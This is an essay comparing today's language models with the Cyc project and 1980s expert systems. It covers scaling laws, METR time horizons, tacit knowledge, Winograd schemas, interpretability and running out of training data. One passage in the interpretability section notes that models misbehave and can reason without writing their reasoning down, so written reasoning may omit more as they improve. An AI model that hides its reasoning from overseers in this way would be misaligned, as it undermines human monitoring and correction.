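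Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. In that paper, loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.050, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy (1/0.050 = 20). The data needed grows as roughly the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow this fast. OpenAI's graphs for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, showed no better scaling, with each equal gain on a mathematics exam requiring compute to be multiplied by a constant factor. Better algorithms reduce the resources needed, but in Ord's view they don't change how fast those requirements grow.

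The size of the exponent depends heavily on how progress is measured. With a floor in the formula, no amount of compute can halve the loss from 3 to 1.5. But a builder might care instead about the distance to the floor, since only that part of the loss can be reduced. By the refitted constants, halving that distance takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or roughly 49 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but far smaller than the factor of a million in Ord's version. Ord estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. If the constants carried over to those models, each generation would have removed a little over half of the remaining reducible loss.

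Ord himself gives the main reply, that usefulness may grow much faster than accuracy. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent the chain can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9 per cent it can be 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the job the model can do. This is only a rough picture, because real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. If longer jobs are worth much more money, a company might reasonably pay 70 times as much for what looks like a slight improvement.

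There was plenty of room to spend more when the scaling laws appeared, and Ord thinks this is why people like Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, found them so exciting. Profits from one model could pay for the next until power, chips or data ran short. Ord concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

Expert systems failed commercially when adding rules cost more than the rules were worth. Language models could fail the same way if the cost of scaling rises steeply enough. Whether they do depends on how much each increase in scale improves their abilities, which the loss doesn't measure.

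### Measuring the length of a task

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures ability more directly, using the time tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long such a person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time, though the model may finish them much faster. Understanding AI describes one of the eight-hour tasks, which is to speed up a program that handles trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, without changing what the program does.

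METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers automatically. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success, p, against the human time, t:

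log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The model will probably fail tasks longer than that.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), based on 228 tasks, reports that the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or every 131 days counting from 2023. The table gives a few results with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last row is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

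| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

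In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The older trend implied less than 20. Within two months, Opus 4.6 was halfway to her figure, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

The intervals widen because the test had too few tasks that were hard for the models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

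METR replaced the plot in November 2026 with one that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced the change in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and growth had not slowed.

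### How much the horizons show

The growth rate in METR's time horizons has held up well when checked. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the second kind, because METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

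The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each task is for AI and compares this with how long it takes people. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably explains some of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4. It can't explain the growth since 2025, which took place above 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

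The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. A program can score nearly all of METR's older tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so METR was measuring ability where training is easiest. In early 2025, Marcus noted that companies showing off inference compute all used mathematics and coding, and he doubted that the gains would carry over to the open-ended real world. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result.

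For the November update, METR tested this with tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

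Evidence from ordinary work also suggests that benchmarks overstate what models can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

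A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail the benchmarks by a year and a half. The growth rate matters more than the gap. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which is more worrying for proponents. Four months is too short to show whether ability on messy work is following the benchmarks at a steady distance or falling further behind, but a few more years of such figures would.

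METR's plot also has dates on its horizontal axis, whereas a scaling law has compute or data. Models improved over those years through better algorithms and new kinds of training as well as scale, so the plot can show that ability is growing quickly, but not that scale is the reason.

The measurements are still an advantage over Cyc, because if returns collapse, the people funding the present bet should find out within a model generation or two. But none of these curves show how far models are from general intelligence. Nobody knows what loss a generally intelligent model would have, or whether a long enough horizon on software tasks would bring the judgment that was missing in the November tests.

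## Learned knowledge and hand-entered knowledge

Proponents also argue that language models learn their knowledge, whereas Cyc's staff typed it in. Hand entry stalled because somebody had to put each piece of knowledge into words, so the difference matters only if learning overcomes that limitation.

### Knowledge that nobody can state

English speakers say "a big red ball" and almost never "a red big ball", though most of them couldn't state the rule they are following. To give an expert system the same knowledge, a knowledge engineer would have to sort adjectives into classes, put the classes in order and deal with exceptions like "big bad wolf".

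A language model learns to put adjectives in the usual order without anyone entering a rule. Each time "red" follows "a big" in the training text, the training procedure makes that continuation slightly more probable. The model uses the same parameters for every sentence, so a change that helps with one pair of adjectives can help with others, including pairs that never appeared in the text.

An expert system contains a rule because an expert believes it, while a language model learns whatever patterns help it predict text. The model can therefore learn widespread mistakes as easily as facts.

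The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. For example, they recognise faces instantly but can't explain how. If much of an expert's skill is "tacit" in this way, interviewing the expert will miss it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that expert systems failed for this reason, because they captured only the shallowest layer of what experts knew.

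Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge separated people from computers, which run on explicit principles. In *AI and Body Knowing*, Lowney (2026) takes recent AI as strong support for Polanyi's account of how knowing works. Lowney finds less support for his boundary between people and computers, and redraws it between living systems and mechanical ones.

Cheng also claims to prove that the most valuable abilities of language models can't be written as rules at all. If they could, Cheng argues, the complete set of rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. But only the expert systems people have built are known to be weaker, and one with vastly more rules might not be. Cheng replies that size isn't the obstacle, citing an ancient Chinese story about a butcher, Cook Ding. The right angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the depth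 of the blade and the force of the cut, and each of these depends on the others. That is a reason Cook Ding can't explain his skill, but it doesn't rule out written rules, since engineers routinely write equations for quantities that depend on one another. The comparison with Cyc requires only the weaker claim that experts couldn't supply such rules, even if the rules could exist.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls the recent turn to learning "Polanyi's revenge", partly as a complaint. He accepts that hand-written rules were hopeless for recognising faces. But he thinks researchers now insist that systems learn from examples even when people can state the knowledge, as when they trained a network on billions of examples to solve a Rubik's Cube. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and tries to work them out by watching.

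Kambhampati's distinction is useful for judging Cyc because a lot of common sense isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. Anyone can say that you have to be awake to eat, but people rarely think to say it. Cyc's staff therefore struggled to enter both knowledge that was too hard to put into words and knowledge that was too obvious to think of.

Some early programs also learned their rules. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules, as the first expert system. Its companion, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn rules for interpreting chemical measurements. A program can therefore learn rules that people can read, at least in a narrow field where people have already chosen the concepts the rules use. King still considers inventing new concepts an unsolved problem for machines.

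### Sutton's lesson and Lenat's objection

Sutton's 2019 essay gives a reason to expect learning to beat hand-built knowledge. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computation available were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge is almost the only way to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper. In slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

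An early case was a speech recognition competition that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. They lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, and much more computation. Sutton thinks hand-built knowledge eventually holds researchers back, because it takes time away from general methods and makes programs more complicated and harder to scale.

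Sutton and Lenat agreed that what people know is too complex for simple theories. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and warns researchers against looking for simple ways to represent space or objects. Lenat had given up on neat general theories, so Cyc used a collection of "micro-theories", including several for time alone, that together covered the common cases. Lenat concluded that people would have to enter all this complexity by hand, while Sutton concluded that researchers should build only the methods that can find it.

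Lenat thought that such methods could never get started. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding ordinary text takes knowledge about the world.
2. Writers leave most of that knowledge out, because their readers already have it.
3. Statistics about words can't supply what is missing.
4. Learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that knows nothing has nowhere to begin.
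5. People must therefore enter the first stock of knowledge by hand, and hoping to do without this is hoping for a free lunch.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second is true but is less of an obstacle to learning from text than Lenat thought. One of his examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Few books state this, but novels often describe red noses and pounding hearts, and they rarely describe what a character's heart looks like. What writers take for granted affects what they write, so a program that has to predict their sentences can learn some of their unstated assumptions.

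The fourth premise may also be true, but the edge of a program's knowledge can start almost at zero. A program can learn that "the" is a common word without knowing anything about the world. Once it knows the common words, it can learn which ones go together, and then grammar and facts. Lenat had in mind a learner that understands a sentence and then stores what it learned, which does take prior knowledge. A model trained to predict text gets credit for partly right predictions, so it can improve long before it understands anything.

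Lenat was right that giving a machine common sense would take a great deal of work, but wrong that people would have to enter the knowledge by hand. Language models acquire it through training, which takes an enormous amount of computation and text.

### The police and the demonstrators

Lenat supported his third premise with an example. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions", and that the questions become trivial for anyone who knows a few things about police and demonstrators.

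This was a reasonable view in 1995, when text statistics often meant counting which words appear near each other. Lenat gave the example of the typo "rest his bare toes on the warm rough wooden sock". The writer clearly meant "dock", but a program that counts words would accept "sock", since "sock" and "toes" often appear together.

The pronoun example goes back to Terry Winograd, who in 1972 used a similar sentence about councilmen refusing demonstrators a permit. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, which he described in full with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Each question has a pronoun that could refer to either of two candidates, and changing a word or short phrase changes the right answer. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and people score about 92 per cent.

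A language model can take this test without being trained for it. The tester replaces the pronoun with each candidate and checks which version the model assigns a higher probability. For Lenat's first sentence, the tester compares "because the police feared violence" with "because the demonstrators feared violence".

WinoGrande, a larger and harder set of about 44,000 similar problems, followed in 2019. The table gives some results on both tests.

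| Year | System | Winograd schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, given no examples | 88.3% | 70.2% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, given five examples | | 87.5% |
| | People | about 92% | 94% |

Programs suddenly got better at working out what pronouns refer to. In a 2016 contest that used problems closely related to the Winograd schemas, the best program scored 58 per cent, well short of the 90 per cent needed for a prize. By 2019 a language model had scored above 90 per cent on the original schemas.

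Critics objected that the models were using surface cues. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the word "predators" goes with lions in almost any text, so a program can pick the lions without working out who ate whom. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* by swapping the two candidates in sentences that still made sense after the swap. The right answer should have swapped too, but the models' answers often did not change.

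Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues designed WinoGrande to remove such cues. People wrote the problems, and an algorithm then discarded any that a simple classifier could solve from patterns in the wording. RoBERTa scored 11 points lower on WinoGrande than on the original schemas, while people did about equally well on both, so cues had probably helped RoBERTa on the older test. But cues can't fully explain the success of language models, because GPT-4 later came within seven points of the human score on the filtered problems.

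Models may also have seen the questions in training. OpenAI found 132 of the original 273 schemas in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format. GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the schemas that OpenAI had not flagged, so memorization doesn't explain most of its score.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Kocijan, Davis, Lukasiewicz, Marcus and Morgenstern, concedes that language models have beaten the test, but not that they have common sense. Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern are not enthusiasts for language models. The test is no longer much use for evaluating new models, and the dispute is now over whether it ever measured common sense.

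Lenat's claim was narrower than that, and it was wrong. He said that statistics could not settle what the pronouns refer to, but a system trained only to predict text settles most of them. Answers that came from subtle cues still count against his claim, because those cues are statistical too. His conclusion that a system needs hand-entered knowledge before it can read therefore loses its main support. A sceptic can still say that picking the right noun takes much less than understanding why police might fear violence. But Lenat chose the example, and Cyc has no published score on it.

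### Human knowledge by another route

Learned knowledge and hand-entered knowledge are not entirely separate, because people wrote the text that language models learn from. In a sense, millions of authors entered the knowledge without knowing it. But they wrote for other people in ordinary language, so nobody had to find the rule behind each sentence and translate it into logic, which was the slow step for Cyc. AI companies still depend on human authors, and they now also pay experts to write training tasks.

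Sutton has come to regard this dependence as a serious fault. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models the next example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

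Sutton's deeper complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what would happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a trained language model's parameters stay the same even when it predicts wrongly in the middle of a conversation. Sutton also thinks predicting text gives a model no goal in the world, and so no standard for telling a good action from a bad one.

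Patel asked why a language model couldn't at least be the starting point. Human text would give it reasonable first attempts, and reinforcement learning could then improve on them, as it had for models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be a mistake, but said it had turned out badly in every past case, and guessed that this was because researchers become attached to the approach.

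The game of Go supports both views. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and beat that version by 100 games to none. Human knowledge helped the first program get started, but its successor became stronger without it. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and score them all. It is much harder to see how a program could learn to run a hospital from experience alone.

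Sutton is now trying to show that a different approach works. He aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's interview with him and his co-founder, Sutton said that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

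Lenat and Sutton, whom some sceptics cite together, object to opposite things. Lenat thought that neural networks had too little human knowledge built in, whereas Sutton thinks that language models have too much. If Sutton is right, Cyc was further from the right approach than language models are.

### What learning gave up

One clear advantage of hand-entered knowledge was that people could trace a conclusion back to its source. Lenat and Marcus made this a central argument for Cyc in 2023. A user can keep asking why, and Cyc can list each step of its reasoning and where each piece of knowledge came from. Lenat and Marcus admit that people don't hold one another to this standard, but they want it for important decisions such as medical ones. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc was also supposed to explain why it chose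 each patient for a clinical study at the Cleveland Clinic, so a doctor who disagreed could see which step was wrong.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that an inference engine runs far too slowly when its logical language can express anything English can. Most systems therefore settle for a simpler language, but Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc found ways around the problem.

Even a complete trace could explain little. Builders of expert systems often gave each rule a number for how certain it was. Lenat recalls that they ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place just so that one rule would override another. Someone reading the trace would see 0.99982 and not know why it wasn't 0.99981. Cyc dropped most of these numbers for that reason. A language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody chose any of them for a reason that a reader could look up.

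Researchers have tried to recover the reasons afterwards. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms by breaking a network into understandable parts and describing how they work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work with a quicker effect on safety, partly because developers increasingly need to find out why current models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, December 2025).

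A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for a trace, because the model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Written reasoning may therefore leave out more as models improve.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks. People usually explain the difficulty by saying that networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron, a unit that combines many inputs into one number. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Researchers could understand almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer, but after ordinary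 improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, they could easily understand 99 to 100 per cent. He thinks that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models also have short descriptions that help predict when they will respond.

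Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It would not provide the kind of trace that Cyc offered, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of them combined to produce one answer. But it would weaken Cheng's claim that a model's most valuable abilities are the ones nobody can explain, and it might eventually let developers find and remove a faulty pattern, much as a knowledge engineer deletes a bad rule. For now, developers often learn that a model has a faulty pattern only when it gives a wrong answer.

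## Running out of training data

Expert systems stalled largely because every new rule took up an expert's time. Language models learn from text that people have written, which is in limited supply. A sceptic would see these as the same problem, since both methods depend on human knowledge and eventually run short of it.

The two shortages start differently, though. Experts could always supply more rules, but every rule was expensive, including the first. Web text costs developers almost nothing per word until they have used it all. The analogy is therefore a prediction about what happens after that. If it holds, progress will again depend on human labour paid by the hour, and each new ability will cost about as much as the one before.

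### What a rule cost

Around 1980, Bennett and Engelmore built two expert systems with EMYCIN, a shell that had Mycin's engine without its medical rules. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, they described getting knowledge out of experts as a "well-known and crucial bottleneck". Their first system, SACON, advised engineers on how to set up a program that simulates stress in structures such as aircraft wings. Under one of its rules, roughly, metal fatigue is a concern if the material is a metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 to 30 per cent, the stress is above 0.9 on a standard scale and the load will repeat between 1,000 and 10,000 times. An expert spent about two months working out 170 such rules, and entering and testing them took about two months more, for a total of roughly four hours a rule.

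Better tools helped with the second system, CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders. Its first 60 rules took about 60 hours. But its knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no experienced physician had yet refined it.

Lenat's team estimated 80 minutes for a common-sense rule, which is in the same range even though everybody is an expert on common sense. The trouble was the number of rules, because Lenat and Guha's figures from around 1990 implied that Cyc would need at least 100 million assertions before it could read. At 80 minutes each, that is 133 million hours, or about 67,000 person-years. Many assertions were easier, since the first million took only about a person-century, or some 12 minutes each. Even at 12 minutes, 100 million would have taken 10,000 person-years, five times the labor the project ever received.

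Lenat hoped that Cyc would do more of this work itself. In the 1985 plan, Lenat and colleagues gave the example of an analogy between treating disease and fighting a war. If Cyc had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no matching rule for medicine, it could identify the gap, propose a rule and fill in most of the details, and a person would only have to check it. This was a plan for a program to write its own training material, and in 2023 people were still checking every new axiom. In Dhar's history, experts remained expensive and the field escaped the bottleneck by moving on to another method.

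### How much text there is

Villalobos, Sevilla and others (2022) made an early forecast for the research group Epoch AI in *Will we run out of ML data?*, comparing the growth of training sets with the amount of text in existence. They expected developers to run out of high-quality text, the kind normally used for training, before 2026, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They called some of their assumptions unrealistic, and colleagues who were polled put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20 per cent.

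The same six researchers revised the forecast in 2024, in a new version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). By then other groups had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than hand-picked collections, so the old line between high and low quality no longer made much sense. The new estimate of the stock has three steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median is 510 trillion and the 95 per cent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
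2. Much of this is junk. Developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model noticeably worse.
3. Developers can train on the same text more than once, which makes it worth three to five times as much.

Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Will we run out of data?*, gives an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because of the third step, that figure counts the same text several times, so the amount of distinct, usable text is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens.

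The revision assumes that the stock of text grows by at most 10 per cent a year, whereas training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The largest training set held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, it would take 3.9 years (log 30/log 2.4) to grow 30-fold and reach 300 trillion. The full model, which also allows for limits on compute, gives a median date of 2028 for training sets to reach the size of the stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, the date comes about a year sooner.

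Later figures allow a second try at the sum. In Epoch AI's list of training sets, GPT-3 used 370 billion tokens in May 2020 and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion in April 2025, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. Across all the language models in the list, going back to 2010, Epoch AI puts the rate at 3.7. Starting from Qwen3, training sets would reach the limit at these times:

| Effective stock | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.7 times a year |
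|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | mid-2026 | early 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | late 2027 | end of 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | early 2029 | late 2027 |

Ten times as much text would delay the limit by less than three years, so private text wouldn't help for long either. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding text from social media and messaging apps would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the limit by a year and a half, but using it would gravely violate users' privacy.

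### What has happened since

The training sets that developers disclose have stopped following the trend. DeepSeek trained the two versions of its V4 model, released in April 2026, on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Both figures are slightly lower than the number Qwen3 used a year earlier. If the largest set had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, it would have held about 86 trillion tokens by then.

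This is weak evidence about the leading American companies, which mostly don't publish such numbers. Epoch AI does list 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. But it lists 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day, so the larger figure may be an artefact of Epoch AI's estimation method.

Limited compute explains the levelling off at least as well as a shortage of text does. DeepMind's Chinchilla work suggested training on about 20 tokens per parameter, which means the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The ideal amount for a run of that size is about 41 trillion tokens, close to what the largest published datasets contain. Using the whole stock of text would take around a hundred times as much compute. So developers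 probably still had text to spare, though not much for an industry that used to multiply its inputs every year.

Models also kept improving while the published training sets did not grow. METR's time horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later. This comparison is loose because the companies that made the models don't disclose their training data. Still, the date in the 2022 forecast has passed, and anyone who took it as the date when progress would end was wrong.

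The scaling-law formula suggests that running out of text may not matter much. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, it predicts that unlimited further text would lower the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens by only about 0.011. However, a small fall in loss can correspond to a large gain in ability.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a finite stock is to train on it several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a large set of controlled experiments. Repeating text helped, with diminishing returns. The researchers extended the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number:

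D′ = U + U·R(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of passes through them, and R measures how slowly repeated tokens lose their value. D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have had the same training effect. With a single pass, D′ equals U, and with any number of passes it can't exceed U(1 + R).

Villalobos and colleagues conclude from this work that repetition can multiply the value of text by at most 3 to 15. At the top of that range, where R is 14, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, ten are worth 7.6 times and fifty are worth 14.6 times. Going from ten passes to fifty takes five times the compute but less than doubles the benefit. The 300-trillion estimate already includes a sensible amount of repetition, so one can't count repetition again as a way to exceed the limit.

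R depends on the training method as well as the text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same framework to compare ordinary models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which learn to restore tokens hidden throughout a passage. Diffusion models got more out of repeated text. One likely reason is that different tokens can be hidden on each pass, so the model has new predictions to make even in a passage it has seen before. A developer with plenty of compute and little text can therefore gain more from repeating text by changing methods, although the gains are still limited.

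Computer code can also partly substitute for prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding code to a fixed amount of prose roughly doubled the useful training data.

### Text that models write

Models can produce as much text as anyone wants. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, more than most of the largest training sets contain.

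The worry is that a model trained on model-generated text learns from a slightly worse copy of human writing, and the next model from a copy of that copy. When Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the one before, the text became increasingly uniform and unrealistic, a result they called model collapse.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human writing, and a model produces a sample of 1,000 words for its successor to learn from. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Real samples are far larger, but many words and phrases are also far rarer than this one, and each generation permanently loses a few of them.

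As the example suggests, the remedy is to keep training on the original human text. If every generation of models does so, each can relearn words that the previous one lost. Villalobos and colleagues list several studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which mixing human and model-written text reduced the damage. Collapse is therefore a danger for developers who discard their human text, which they have no reason to do.

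DeepSeek's practice fits this. The Decoder reports that the company filtered automatically generated text out of the web pages it used for V4. In the later stages of training, however, it relied heavily on distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, using text its own models had produced for that purpose.

A model that avoids collapse when trained on its own output doesn't necessarily improve. It can't learn the population of a town by training on its own guesses about it. But a model trained on other people's work can sometimes do better than any of them. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) mentions language models that learned chess from the games of weak players and then played better than any game they had trained on. Weak players probably make different mistakes, so choosing the move most of them would make leads to better play than the typical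 player's. This works only to the extent that their mistakes differ. To improve further, the model needs feedback on which of its own answers are right.

### Answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do this. Carlini describes how DeepSeek used it to make its R1 model from an ordinary language model called V3. V3 tried to solve many hard problems, and reinforcement learning then strengthened whatever had led to the right answers.

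The result of the check is information the model didn't have when it wrote the answer. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. A hundred attempts yield about ten correct solutions, and learning from them might raise its success rate to two in ten, so the next hundred attempts yield about twenty. Nobody has to write out solutions, but the method does need problems, a reliable check, and a model that succeeds at least occasionally, because it learns from its correct solutions.

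Some AI systems had already learned from machine-generated data. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on artificial geometry problems. Because of these successes, Villalobos and colleagues considered model-written data one of the most promising ways past the limit on training data, but they doubted whether it would work as well where answers are hard to verify.

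In March 2025, Carlini wasn't sure that the success would last either, and thought reinforcement learning might be a one-off trick. Carlini would become much more sceptical if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the current one's output. DeepSeek's use of distillation in V4 is arguably an example of such training, and METR's time horizons, which come mostly from tasks that a program can score, were still rising quickly in late 2026.

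Experiments can also provide a check. King describes Adam, a robot that studied the genes of yeast. It formed competing hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory equipment and revised its estimate of how likely each hypothesis was. Adam could get results that no one had already written down. The last stage of Lenat's plan for Cyc was similar. But an experiment with living cells takes far longer than running code, so it yields much less training signal for the same money.

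### Paying experts again

Hiring people to write more ordinary text is impractical. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, and the amount of text would be of the same order of magnitude as Common Crawl, a single existing collection of web pages.

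Most of what AI companies now buy from experts is problems, rules for grading answers, and practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt a job and get a score. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on both data forecasts, left Epoch AI to help lead Mechanize, a start-up that builds these environments.

On its face, this looks like knowledge engineering, because experts again spend hours putting what they know into a form a machine can use, one field at a time. LeCun complained about how much it costs to pay experts for example answers, and an engineer building SACON could have made the same complaint.

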